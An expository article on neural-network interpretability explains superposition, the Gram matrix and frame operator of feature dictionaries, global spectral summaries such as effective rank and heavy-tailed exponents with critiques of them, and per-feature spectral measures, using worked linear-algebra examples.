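# Spectral analysis of individual features in neural networks

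## Features, overlaps and eigenvalues: the background

Spectral analysis of individual features is a technique in neural-network interpretability, the study of what the internal quantities of a trained network represent. A layer of a network turns each input into a list of d numbers, its activations. A feature, meaning a property of the input such as a text being in French, often corresponds to a direction in this d-dimensional space. The eigenvalues of a matrix of these directions summarise the layer as a whole, but they don't determine how any one direction lies in the space, so two layers with the same eigenvalues can arrange their features differently. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposed describing each feature separately, by how much of its vector lies in each of the matrix's eigenspaces. The method relies on linear algebra and on the idea that networks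 make their features overlap.

### Features as directions

There is no settled definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron (one of the d coordinates of the layer). They wrote with the third in mind, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. For the algebra, it is enough to define a feature as a property of the input that the network represents by a vector wᵢ. When several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …. The strengths can depend on the input sentence or image in any nonlinear way, as long as the activation is this sum.

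If every feature had its own neuron, one could interpret a network one neuron at a time. But many neurons are "polysemantic": they respond to several unrelated properties. Superposition is one explanation. The network represents n features in d dimensions with n larger than d, so some feature vectors must overlap, meaning that they are not perpendicular. Polysemantic neurons alone are weak evidence for superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating perpendicular feature vectors away from the neurons' coordinate axes also produces neurons that respond to mixtures, even though no two features overlap.

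Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) observe in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that a language model has to tell apart more than fifty thousand tokens (words or fragments of words), and many more abstract concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. Only d vectors can be exactly perpendicular in d dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with d. Among n vectors of length 1, at least one pair has a dot product of size √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) or more. For 50,000 vectors in 4,000 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.015, so overlap is unavoidable but need not be large.

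None of this proves that large language models use superposition. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that for them it "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". It is hard to prove because nobody has a list of the features that such a model represents, so researchers cannot count the features or measure their overlaps directly.

### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues got around the difficulty by training small networks on synthetic data whose features they had chosen themselves. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W with d rows and n columns compresses the input to h = Wx, and column i of W is the feature vector wᵢ. The transpose of the same matrix then reads the features back:

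x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a list of numbers, one per feature, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

For a single feature the reconstruction is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The term |wᵢ|²xᵢ is the feature's own signal. The sum after it is interference, which other active features add to this reading because their vectors overlap with wᵢ. Since the loss squares errors, the natural measure of interference between two features is their squared overlap, (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

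Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result on linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features at full length, and the right-hand sum rises as their vectors overlap. In a linear network, the increase from overlap always cancels the decrease from representing an extra feature, so the trained network represents the d most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest.

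When features are sparse, a ReLU reduces the interference between them, as an example with two features in one dimension shows. Let w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only feature 1 is active, h is positive, so ReLU(h) returns x₁ exactly and the reading for feature 2, ReLU(−h), is correctly zero. The scheme fails only when both features are active at once, which happens on every input when S = 0 but on one input in a hundred when S = 0.9. In Shi and colleagues' analysis, the share of variance that a ReLU read-out explains approaches 1 as the features become rarer, while the share for the best linear read-out stays at one half.

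The same logic applies to five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features are dense, the trained network gives each of the two most important features its own dimension and does not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring vectors in a pentagon have a positive overlap, so an active feature produces small false readings for its neighbours. ReLU does not remove these by itself, so the network learns a negative constant bᵢ that pushes them below zero.

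Sparsity also solves a more basic problem, that different inputs can produce the same activation. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. Red, green and blue are represented by three unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) then land on the same point, so no decoder can separate them. Allowing at most two of the three colours at once removes the ambiguity, but it also excludes salmon and white, which need all three.

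A feature can have a column in W without being stored. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that in narrow toy models the features split into two groups, one with vectors of appreciable length and one with vectors near zero, even when all the features are statistically alike. It is uncertain how far any of this applies to large networks, and Elhage and colleagues themselves call it very unclear.

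### Two matrices from one dictionary

The matrix W, with one column per feature, is the dictionary. The Gram matrix M = WᵀW is n × n. Its entry in row i and column j is the overlap wᵢ · wⱼ, so its diagonal contains the squared lengths of the columns of W. The toy model's reconstruction uses this matrix. The frame operator F = WWᵀ is d × d and equals the sum of wᵢwᵢᵀ over all features. Its name comes from frame theory, the branch of mathematics that studies sets with more vectors than their space has dimensions.

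A dictionary of three features in the plane illustrates eigenvalues and eigenspaces. The features are arrows of length 1 from the origin: w₁ points right, w₂ points left and w₃ points straight up. For this dictionary, F doubles horizontal distances and leaves vertical distances unchanged. Most arrows change direction under F; for instance, (0.6, 0.8) goes to (1.2, 0.8). Horizontal arrows only become twice as long, so 2 is an eigenvalue of F and the horizontal line is its eigenspace. Vertical arrows stay the same, so the vertical line is the eigenspace of the eigenvalue 1. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of all the features along its line, which is 2 horizontally (from w₁ and w₂) and 1 vertically (from w₃).

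Projecting an arrow onto an eigenspace means dropping a perpendicular from the arrow's tip to the eigenspace. If the eigenspaces are the two coordinate axes, the arrow (0.6, 0.8) has the projections (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8). Their squared lengths are 0.36 and 0.64, which by Pythagoras add up to the arrow's squared length of 1. The same holds in any number of dimensions because the eigenspaces of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular. The per-feature measure of Ivanov and colleagues divides squared length in this way.

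An eigenspace can have more than one dimension. For the three colour vectors, F multiplies every vector in the plane by 3/2, so the whole plane is a single eigenspace and any two perpendicular axes could serve as eigenvectors. Individual eigenvectors would therefore partly reflect an arbitrary choice by the software, so the analysis uses eigenspaces and their projections, written Pₑ for eigenspace e.

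M and F have the same non-zero eigenvalues. Suppose that Mv = λv with λ greater than zero. Then

F(Wv) = WWᵀWv = W(Mv) = λ(Wv)

and Wv is not the zero vector, since its squared length is vᵀMv = λ|v|². So λ is an eigenvalue of F as well, with Wv as its eigenvector. The same argument with Wᵀ leads back from F to M, and the matching eigenspaces have the same dimension. Ivanov and colleagues state the correspondence for projections: if Eₑ is the projection onto an eigenspace of M with eigenvalue λₑ, then Pₑ = WEₑWᵀ/λₑ.

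F and M differ only in their number of zero eigenvalues. On the sheet of paper, F has the eigenvalues 2 and 1, and M has 2, 1 and 0. The zero belongs to the combination (1, 1, 0), because w₁ and w₂ cancel when they are equally active and contribute nothing to h. Elhage and colleagues formally define a linear representation as being in superposition when WᵀW is not invertible, which means that it has a zero eigenvalue. Taken literally, this criterion also covers a network that ignores its surplus features, because columns of zeros in W produce zero eigenvalues too. Shi and colleagues' stricter criterion requires that the feature vectors overlap and that a single decoder of a stated kind recovers each feature to a stated accuracy.

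What separates M from F is their response to the order of the features, which is usually arbitrary. Here is M for the three arrows, before and after w₂ and w₃ swap places:

```
order w1, w2, w3        order w1, w3, w2
  1  -1   0               1   0  -1
 -1   1   0               0   1   0
  0   0   1              -1   0   1
```

On the left, the entries for the opposite pair form a visible block, and on the right they are separated. In general, reordering multiplies W on the right by a permutation matrix Q, for which QQᵀ is the identity. M becomes QᵀMQ, which has the same entries in new places, while F becomes WQQᵀWᵀ, which equals F.

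Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a slightly larger example, in which rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form an opposite pair on the axis perpendicular to it. M shows two blocks when the columns for each group are adjacent, while F has the eigenvalue 3/2 on the plane and 2 on the axis whatever the order of the columns. Sorting M by hand is possible with five features but not with a dictionary of tens of thousands of columns.

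F has only a limited advantage over M. Reordering the features moves the entries of M but doesn't change its eigenvalues, and rotating activation space rotates the eigenspaces of F while leaving M unchanged. Ivanov and colleagues call their diagnostics basis-invariant. This is true of the eigenvalues and, because feature vectors and eigenspaces rotate together, of the share of each feature's squared length in each eigenspace, but it isn't true of the entries of F.

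### Where the vectors come from

All of this assumes a known dictionary of features. In a toy model the dictionary is already known, because the experimenter chose the inputs and column i of W corresponds to input i by construction.

A trained language model has something similar at its output. Its last matrix, called the unembedding matrix or language-model head, holds one vector per token. The dot product of each vector with the final activation gives that token's score as the next token. Liu and colleagues treated these vectors as the features and on that basis reported strong superposition in four families of open models. The labels are certain, and the vectors are actual weights. It is less certain that the model represents anything in units of tokens, and the intermediate layers have no such ready-made list of features.

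For those layers, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that takes an activation h, computes a list of coefficients ReLU(Eh), and rebuilds h as D times that list. Its training penalises both the rebuilding error and the number of coefficients in use, so that each activation is approximated by a weighted sum of a few columns of D. These columns, called decoder vectors, serve as the dictionary, but they are only estimates of the network's features. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can score well on the usual tests while splitting one feature of the network into several, and that SAEs whose vectors barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several such tests. A spectrum computed from decoder vectors therefore describes the SAE, and it describes the model only to the extent that the SAE is right.

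Writing W at all also assumes that each feature is one vector. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need several dimensions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. To find such features, they grouped SAE decoder vectors by cosine similarity and inspected the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 they found circles on which the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century lie in order, and in Mistral 7B they found circles for the days and months.

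They then tested whether models compute with such circles, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In these two models, the researchers moved the activation to another day's position on a fitted circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, so having a circle does not show that a model can use it. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable cases and could not say whether this was due to their method or to the models.

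A dictionary represents a circle of weekdays as several columns that lie in one plane and overlap heavily. The Gram matrix records these overlaps in the same way as the overlap between two unrelated features that happen to share a dimension. Ivanov and colleagues call the sharing among weekdays structural and the other kind incidental, since features that rarely occur together can reuse the same dimensions with little harm. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) criticizes earlier work for treating the side effects of overlap mostly as random and making little effort to find patterns in them. The squared overlap does not distinguish structural from incidental sharing. Using a dictionary of single vectors therefore assumes that each feature in the network has a single direction. Where that assumption fails, some of the apparent interference between columns is the internal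 shape of one feature.

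## What the global spectrum measures and what it leaves out

Researchers can compute a layer's eigenvalues without knowing any of its features, and most spectral work on neural networks has used eigenvalues alone. Different studies compute them from different matrices. For a layer's weights V, the matrix is usually VᵀV. For activations, it is the covariance matrix over many inputs, whose eigenvalues are the variances of the activations along its eigenvectors. For a dictionary W, it is the frame operator F. In all three cases the result is a list of positive numbers λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λᵣ, called the global spectrum, which researchers summarize with the same formulas.

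### Counting dimensions and fitting tails

A spectrum with r positive eigenvalues occupies r dimensions, but some of them may hardly matter. Three summaries give a softer count:

stable rank = Σλₖ / λ₁

participation ratio = (Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ²

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ = λₖ / Σλₖ

The stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank all equal r when the eigenvalues are equal, and approach 1 as one eigenvalue outgrows the rest. Between these extremes, they weight small eigenvalues differently. The stable rank is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares pₖ, and many small eigenvalues can raise it much more than they raise the stable rank. The stable rank is always at most the participation ratio, which is always at most the effective rank.

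The name "effective rank" also covers two conventions. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, compute the shares from the singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) squares the singular values first, which gives the formula above. The choice can matter a good deal:

| Summary | Eigenvalues 2 and 1 | One eigenvalue of 100, a hundred of 1 |
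|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.5 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 1.89 | 20 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 1.97 | 89 |
| Rank | 2 | 101 |

Two further summaries describe the shape of the spectrum. One fits a power law to the upper end of the eigenvalue histogram, ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α) for λ above some cut-off λ_min. With k eigenvalues above the cut-off, the usual estimate is α = 1 + k / Σ log(λᵢ/λ_min). The other fits the decay of the eigenvalues with rank, λⱼ ∝ j^(−a), where λⱼ is the j-th largest eigenvalue. Many papers write α for both exponents, but a heavier tail means a smaller α and a larger a. If λⱼ ∝ j^(−a), the number of eigenvalues larger than λ is proportional to λ^(−1/a), and differentiating gives α = 1 + 1/a. For instance, α = 2 corresponds to a = 1, and α = 6 to a = 0.2.

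### Heavy tails in weight matrices

In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Martin and Mahoney built a theory of training on the histogram of weight eigenvalues. Before training, the entries of V are independent random numbers, and the eigenvalues of VᵀV fill a bounded range of known shape. After training, the histogram often has a long tail of large eigenvalues. According to the theory, called heavy-tailed self-regularisation, the tail comes from correlations that the weights acquire during training, which indicate that training itself has restrained the network's complexity. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reported heavy tails in nearly all large pretrained networks and associated smaller tail exponents with better generalisation (performance on data outside the training set).

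In 2021, Martin and co-workers found that several norms and exponents, averaged over a network's layers, predicted the quality of image models well when the models compared were from the same group (recounted in Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026, *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*). By the accompanying rule of thumb, a well-trained layer has an exponent α between 2 and 6, while a value below 2 suggests overfitting and a value above 6 suggests underfitting. Engineers have since used α to decide how heavily to prune each layer and how to set its learning rate.

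In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) argue against this use of the exponent, partly with a simple calculation. In a two-layer ReLU network, one can multiply the first weight matrix by a positive number b and the second by 1/b without changing any output. The eigenvalues of the first layer are multiplied by b², so any summary that depends on their absolute size can take any value for the same function. Rescaling does not change the exponent α or the stable rank, so this objection does not apply to them.

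Experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues count against α as a guide to accuracy. Some layers of a trained network are "robust": the network still works after their weights are returned to their initial values or replaced with new random ones. The researchers trained 100 small fully connected networks to recognise handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8% and an average α between 3.8 and 4.8 in every layer. They then reset one layer at a time. Returning the third, fourth or fifth layer to its initial weights lowered accuracy by less than two points, yet it scattered α far outside the range from 2 to 6. Drawing new random weights for any layer lowered accuracy by about 87 points, and α scattered in much the same way. Averaged over layers, the Spearman correlation between α and accuracy was −0.05. (This correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1, when one reverses the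 other, through 0, when they are unrelated, to 1, when they agree fully.) Repeating the randomisation in two pretrained image models and two sizes of GPT-2 gave correlations between −0.13 and 0.01. Six other summaries, including the stable rank, did no better.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained networks whose singular values they held fixed, which kept α between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20. The three groups reached about the same accuracy, although all did worse than normally trained networks. Networks can therefore learn this task without an α between 2 and 6. They attribute the usual values of α partly to standard initialisation and partly to the optimiser.

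The paper's title claims more than its experiments show. In ordinary practice, nobody randomises a layer after training, so a summary could fail this test and still rank normally trained networks. In the paper's own results, networks that started with an average α between 1 and 3 never learned to generalise, which is also evidence that α is not completely irrelevant. The experiments do show that a single layer's α doesn't prove that the layer is well trained or that the network needs it.

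Counterexamples also occur in ordinary training. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compared language models that had a standard normalisation step with models that replaced it with a bounded function. In one pair trained on 118 million tokens, α was below 6 in 92.2% of the modified model's layers and 63.6% of the standard model's, but the modified model's validation loss was 27.9% higher.

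Wilson and colleagues, whose group includes Mahoney, defend the link between weight spectra and quality with a different quantity. Under simplifying assumptions, among them that the last layer fits the training data exactly with the smallest possible weights, they derived a score that needs only the last layer's weights. With its one free parameter set to the best value, the score is a constant plus

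½ log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

and a lower score should mean a better model. Across many image models pretrained on ImageNet, the Spearman correlation between score and accuracy was −0.71. It was −0.66 for six language models of the Pythia family and −0.77 for six of the Qwen3.5 family. With only six models, however, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the language-model results are suggestive at most. The score showed no correlation with accuracy in vision transformers or in models that randomly drop inputs to the last layer during training, and the older heavy-tail measures failed there as well.

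This is also a weaker defence of heavy tails than the title implies. The ratio of the two means is smallest when all eigenvalues are equal, which is the opposite of a heavy tail. Heaviness enters the argument only when Wilson and colleagues assume a particular family of spectra, and within that family they find an optimal heaviness, not that heavier is always better. In their image models, test error was lowest when the fitted heaviness reached this optimum. But to get this match during training, they set the free parameter using the epoch with the lowest test error, so the curve relied on the test data it was meant to make unnecessary.

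### Effective rank and the participation ratio

Garrido and colleagues used effective rank for a more modest purpose, to choose among training runs when no labelled data are available. They studied image networks trained without labels to produce similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. Such training can fail by squeezing all outputs into a few dimensions. A linear classifier on top cannot undo this, because a linear map cannot increase the rank of its input, except by the one dimension that a constant term can add. High rank is therefore necessary for separating many classes, but it does not guarantee that they are separable.

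Garrido and colleagues ran experiments covering 110 networks, five training methods and eleven datasets, and estimated the effective rank from 25,600 images. For each of nine training settings, such as the learning rate or the weight of a term in the loss, they compared the run with the highest effective rank with the run they would have picked using a labelled ImageNet test. Choosing by effective rank lost less than half a percentage point of ImageNet accuracy on average. A rival method, α-ReQ, which fits the decay exponent of the spectrum, led to some much worse choices. When the learning rate of one training method varied, α-ReQ selected a network with 36.2% accuracy although one with 59.7% was available. On the other datasets, α-ReQ did better than effective rank for five of the nine settings, by half a point or less, and worse for two, by seven and eight points.

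Garrido and colleagues qualify the claim by reporting that, on a dataset of car photographs, the best run of one method did not have the highest rank. They also advise comparing ranks only between runs of the same method, because rank is one of several influences on performance.

The evidence for language models is similar. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters on 8 to 128 billion tokens, varying the batch size, learning rate and weight decay. It concluded that the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which Liu, Liu and Gore treated as a dictionary of token vectors, is "predictive but not deterministic" of performance. *Layer by Layer* (2025) uses the entropy of a layer's representations to judge their quality for downstream tasks, and proves that a large effective rank implies a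 high entropy.

Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, tracked the participation ratio and related summaries before and after the nonlinearity in the feed-forward blocks of language models. They found that the patterns correlate with generalisation and respond predictably to the choice of optimiser and normalisation. The stable rank can help predict when some recent optimisers, such as Muon, should help. These optimisers make all the singular values of a gradient matrix equal. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) derives a condition that compares how evenly the gradient spreads over its singular values with the stable rank of the incoming activations. A low stable rank favours such optimisers, and the study found low stable ranks at intermediate layers of small language models throughout training.

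### Activation spectra during training

In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) report the most detailed recent test of a decay exponent. They trained language models with 12, 36 and 48 layers and up to 3.57 billion parameters. For each model they computed the covariance of the activations on a fixed set of held-out text, divided the eigenvalues by their sum, and measured the slope a over a band of ranks. They used ranks 100 to 200 for the 12-layer models and higher ranks for larger models, reasoning that larger models have already learned the features at lower ranks.

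They used the slope to compare batch sizes (the amount of text a model processes before each weight update). After tuning the learning rate for each batch size, they recorded how many tokens each run needed to reach a target loss. Runs that reached the same loss with different batch sizes had systematically different activation spectra. The slope early in training already indicated which batch size would need the fewest tokens, with flatter tails corresponding to fewer tokens. Within an architecture, the Spearman correlation between early slope and tokens needed averaged 0.97 for the 12-layer models and 0.95 for the larger ones.

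These correlations are high but come from few runs. Each 12-layer architecture had at most six batch sizes and the 36-layer ones had four, and four runs fall into perfect order by chance one time in 24. The reported correlation of 0.93 across architectures uses slopes rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each architecture, so it does not show that raw slopes are comparable between architectures. In the 36-layer models, the correlation was strongest at the deepest layer measured and was weak or had the wrong sign at early and middle layers.

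Liu, Paquette and Sous also used the spectra to sort improvements in model design. Some changes, such as letting the output matrix differ from the input embedding, shifted the largest eigenvalues of the activations. Others, such as restricting how far back the model can attend, mainly affected the gradient spectra. Changes that only made the computation faster shifted the activation spectra less.

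To explain the early signal, they used an arithmetic task whose useful features are known in advance to be waves of certain frequencies around a cycle of numbers. They proved in a simplified model that, of two runs with equal early progress, the one with the flatter tail will learn the remaining features sooner. But they had to measure the strength of each frequency separately to tell whether a network had learned the right features, because the eigenvalues do not identify the features.

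*Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations*, an earlier abstract by the same three authors, associated larger exponents with better generalisation, whereas *Spectral Lens* associates smaller exponents early in training with faster learning. The findings need not conflict, since they concern different outcomes and *Spectral Lens* measures only one band of the spectrum. They do show that whether a decay exponent is "good" or "bad" depends on the quantity it is supposed to predict. Global summaries work best for comparing runs that differ in one or two settings, and they become unreliable across architectures or for single layers.

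### One spectrum, many dictionaries

None of these studies needed to know the features, because different sets of features can have the same frame operator F. Reordering the features replaces W with WQ, where Q is a permutation matrix, and leaves F unchanged because QQᵀ = I, the identity. Every orthogonal n × n matrix (a rotation or reflection of n-dimensional space) satisfies the same equation, so W and WQ have the same frame operator for any such Q. The eigenvalues of F therefore can't distinguish the features in W from those in WQ.

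For a general Q, however, column j of WQ is Q₁ⱼw₁ + Q₂ⱼw₂ + … + Qₙⱼwₙ, a mixture of all the old features. So the lengths of the features and their overlaps also change.

Conversely, if two d × n dictionaries have the same frame operator, some orthogonal Q turns one into the other. The entry of F in row a and column b is the dot product of rows a and b of W. Two sets of vectors with the same dot products have the same lengths and angles, so a rotation or reflection carries one set onto the other. F therefore determines the features up to the choice of Q. The eigenvalues alone also leave the orientation of the eigenspaces undetermined, but this does not affect the overlaps.

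In a language model's unembedding matrix, a random Q would replace each token's vector with a mixture of all the tokens' vectors. The model's predictions would become nonsense, but the matrix's stable rank, participation ratio, effective rank and power-law exponent would stay the same because its spectrum would not change. By contrast, the experiments of Mason-Williams and colleagues changed the spectrum but largely preserved the function.

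The eigenvalues do restrict the lengths of the features. Let r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … ≥ rₙ > 0 be the squared lengths, and let all d eigenvalues be positive. Needham and Shonkwiler, in *Toric Symplectic Geometry and Full Spark Frames*, state the exact condition, which goes back to Casazza and Leon. A dictionary with these squared lengths and eigenvalues exists if and only if

r₁ + … + rₙ = λ₁ + … + λ_d

and, for every k from 1 to d,

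r₁ + … + rₖ ≤ λ₁ + … + λₖ

The result is stated for complex vectors, but the same condition holds for real ones. The squared lengths are the diagonal entries of M, so this follows from the Schur–Horn theorem, which gives the possible diagonals of a symmetric matrix with given eigenvalues.

With three features and the eigenvalues 2 and 1, the squared lengths must sum to 3 and none may exceed 2. Squared lengths of 1, 1 and 1 are possible, and so are 2, ½ and ½. In the second case, the longest feature accounts for the whole eigenvalue 2, so it must lie alone on that axis while the other two share the second axis. Squared lengths of 2.5, ¼ and ¼ are impossible because the first exceeds 2.

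Even when the lengths are fixed as well, the arrangement can vary. Take two sets of three features, all of length 1:

- Set A: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1)
- Set B: (1, 0), (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2

Set A consists of the three arrows from the introduction of eigenvalues above, and its frame operator is diag(2, 1), the matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In set B, the first feature contributes diag(1, 0) to the frame operator. The other two contribute

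½ [1 1; 1 1] + ½ [1 −1; −1 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. The sum is again diag(2, 1). Every global summary therefore agrees: both sets have a stable rank of 1.5 and a participation ratio of (2 + 1)² / (2² + 1²) = 1.8. The Gram matrices, rounded to two places, differ:

```
set A                  set B
  1   -1    0            1.00   0.71   0.71
 -1    1    0            0.71   1.00   0.00
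  0    0    1            0.71   0.00   1.00
```

In set A, the first two features lie on one axis and the third lies alone on the other. In set B, the first feature overlaps with both of the others, which are perpendicular to each other, so every feature overlaps with at least one other. The matrix Q that transforms A into B has the columns (0, −1, 0), (1, 0, 1)/√2 and (1, 0, −1)/√2. It reverses the second feature of A to give the first of B, and combines the first and third of A to give the other two.

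These sets belong to a continuous family. Any two perpendicular vectors of length 1 in the plane contribute the identity matrix to F, and adding the feature (1, 0) gives diag(2, 1). Rotating the perpendicular pair while keeping (1, 0) fixed therefore leaves F unchanged. Up to order and sign, these rotations produce every set of three length-1 features with this frame operator. If the pair is at angle t, its squared overlaps with (1, 0) are cos²t and sin²t. Set A has t = 0, with all the overlap on one feature, and set B has t = 45 degrees, with the overlap split equally.

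The sum cos²t + sin²t is always 1, and this is a case of a general rule. Since the sum of all squared entries of M equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues,

Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² = Σλₖ² − Σ|wᵢ|⁴

If the feature lengths are known, the eigenvalues determine the total squared overlap between a dictionary's features, but not which features overlap. The total is 5 − 3 = 2 for both A and B, counting each pair twice.

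The two sets also behave differently in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. If one feature is active at a time with strength 1 and b = 0, the squared errors over the three cases add up to 2 for both sets without the ReLU, which is the total squared overlap. The ReLU removes set A's error, because its only overlap is negative, but leaves set B's error at 2, because its overlaps are positive. This contrast depends partly on sign, since reversing the second and third features of B makes their overlaps with the first negative and the error disappears. But reversing signs amounts to choosing a diagonal Q with entries of 1 and −1, so the error with the ReLU can also change while F stays the same.

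Set A is rare among arrangements with its spectrum. Needham and Shonkwiler prove for complex vectors that, if every inequality in the condition on lengths is strict, any d features in a randomly chosen dictionary with those lengths and eigenvalues span d dimensions with probability 1. The squared lengths 1, 1 and 1 satisfy the strict inequalities, since 1 < 2 and 2 < 3. Set A is an exception because its two opposite features lie on one line. Such exceptions are also rare in the real family above, where two of the features fall on one line only at isolated angles. If a trained network has an arrangement like A, the eigenvalues alone do not explain it, and something else in the training must favour it.

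Ivanov and colleagues argue that two models with similar heavy-tailed spectra could differ widely in how their individual features interfere. Sets A and B prove that this is possible in the smallest case, but not that trained networks differ in this way. The spectrum constrains the total capacity through the number of dimensions and the squared length along each, but it does not determine how the features divide that capacity. That division depends on where each feature lies relative to the eigenspaces. Every feature in A lies along one of the two axes, while two features in B have their squared length split equally between the axes.

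## The spectral measure of one feature: interference and effective dimensionality

Ivanov and colleagues describe where a feature lies by listing how much of its squared length falls in each eigenspace of F, along with that eigenspace's eigenvalue. They call this list the feature's spectral measure. For the vector (1, 1)/√2 from set B, the measure is one half at eigenvalue 2 and one half at eigenvalue 1. The mean of this measure determines how much the feature overlaps with the dictionary as a whole and what fraction of a dimension it has to itself.

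### Dividing a feature among eigenspaces

A symmetric matrix is a sum of projections weighted by its eigenvalues. For the frame operator,

F = Σₑ λₑPₑ

where the sum runs over the distinct positive eigenvalues and Pₑ projects a vector onto eigenspace e. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so PₑPₑ = Pₑ. Different eigenspaces are perpendicular, so projecting onto one and then onto another gives zero. For sets A and B, F is 2 times the projection onto the horizontal axis plus 1 times the projection onto the vertical axis.

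Applying each Pₑ to a feature wᵢ cuts it into perpendicular pieces Pₑwᵢ. These pieces add up to wᵢ only if no part of the feature points in a direction u that F sends to zero. That can't happen. If Fu = 0, then

0 = uᵀWWᵀu = |Wᵀu|²

and the entries of Wᵀu are the overlaps of u with the features, so u is perpendicular to all of them. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the pieces then add up to |wᵢ|². Dividing by |wᵢ|² gives the shares

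pᵢₑ = |Pₑwᵢ|² / |wᵢ|²

which are never negative and sum to 1. The only requirement is that wᵢ is not the zero vector.

The shares by themselves don't tell how crowded each eigenspace is. The eigenvalue does, since it is the sum of the squared components of all features along any direction in that eigenspace. The spectral measure therefore places each share at its eigenvalue:

μᵢ = Σₑ pᵢₑ δ(λₑ)

Here δ(λₑ) means a weight of 1 at the point λₑ. The result is a probability distribution over eigenvalues, so it has a mean and a variance.

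In set A, each of the two opposite features has its whole measure at 2, and the third has its whole measure at 1. In set B, the feature (1, 0) has its whole measure at 2, and each of the other two has half at 2 and half at 1.

The global spectrum is a weighted sum of the individual measures. Adding up the squared length that all features have in eigenspace e gives

Σᵢ |wᵢ|²pᵢₑ = λₑ × (dimension of eigenspace e)

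For the eigenvalue 2, the features in set A contribute 1 + 1 + 0 and those in set B contribute 1 + ½ + ½, so both sets total 2. For the eigenvalue 1, they contribute 0 + 0 + 1 and 0 + ½ + ½, so both total 1. The eigenvalues determine these totals, and the spectral measures show how much each feature contributes to them.

One can also calculate the shares from the Gram matrix M. Let Eₑ be the projection onto the eigenspace of M that matches eigenspace e of F. Inserting Pₑ = WEₑWᵀ/λₑ into wᵢᵀPₑwᵢ gives the i-th diagonal entry of MEₑM/λₑ, and since MEₑ = λₑEₑ, this is λₑ(Eₑ)ᵢᵢ. So

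pᵢₑ = λₑ(Eₑ)ᵢᵢ / |wᵢ|²

In set A, the eigenvector of M for the eigenvalue 2 is (1, −1, 0)/√2. The first diagonal entry of the projection onto this eigenvector is ½, so the first feature's share at 2 is 2 × ½ = 1, as before. One eigendecomposition of either matrix therefore gives the measures of all n features.

### The same construction in physics

This procedure defines a measure for any symmetric matrix and any non-zero vector, not only those from neural networks, because by the spectral theorem the eigenspaces of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular and together fill the space. A vector that is not a combination of features may also have a share at the eigenvalue zero. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of quantum mechanics, which uses the theorem to split a state into eigenvectors of an observable quantity.

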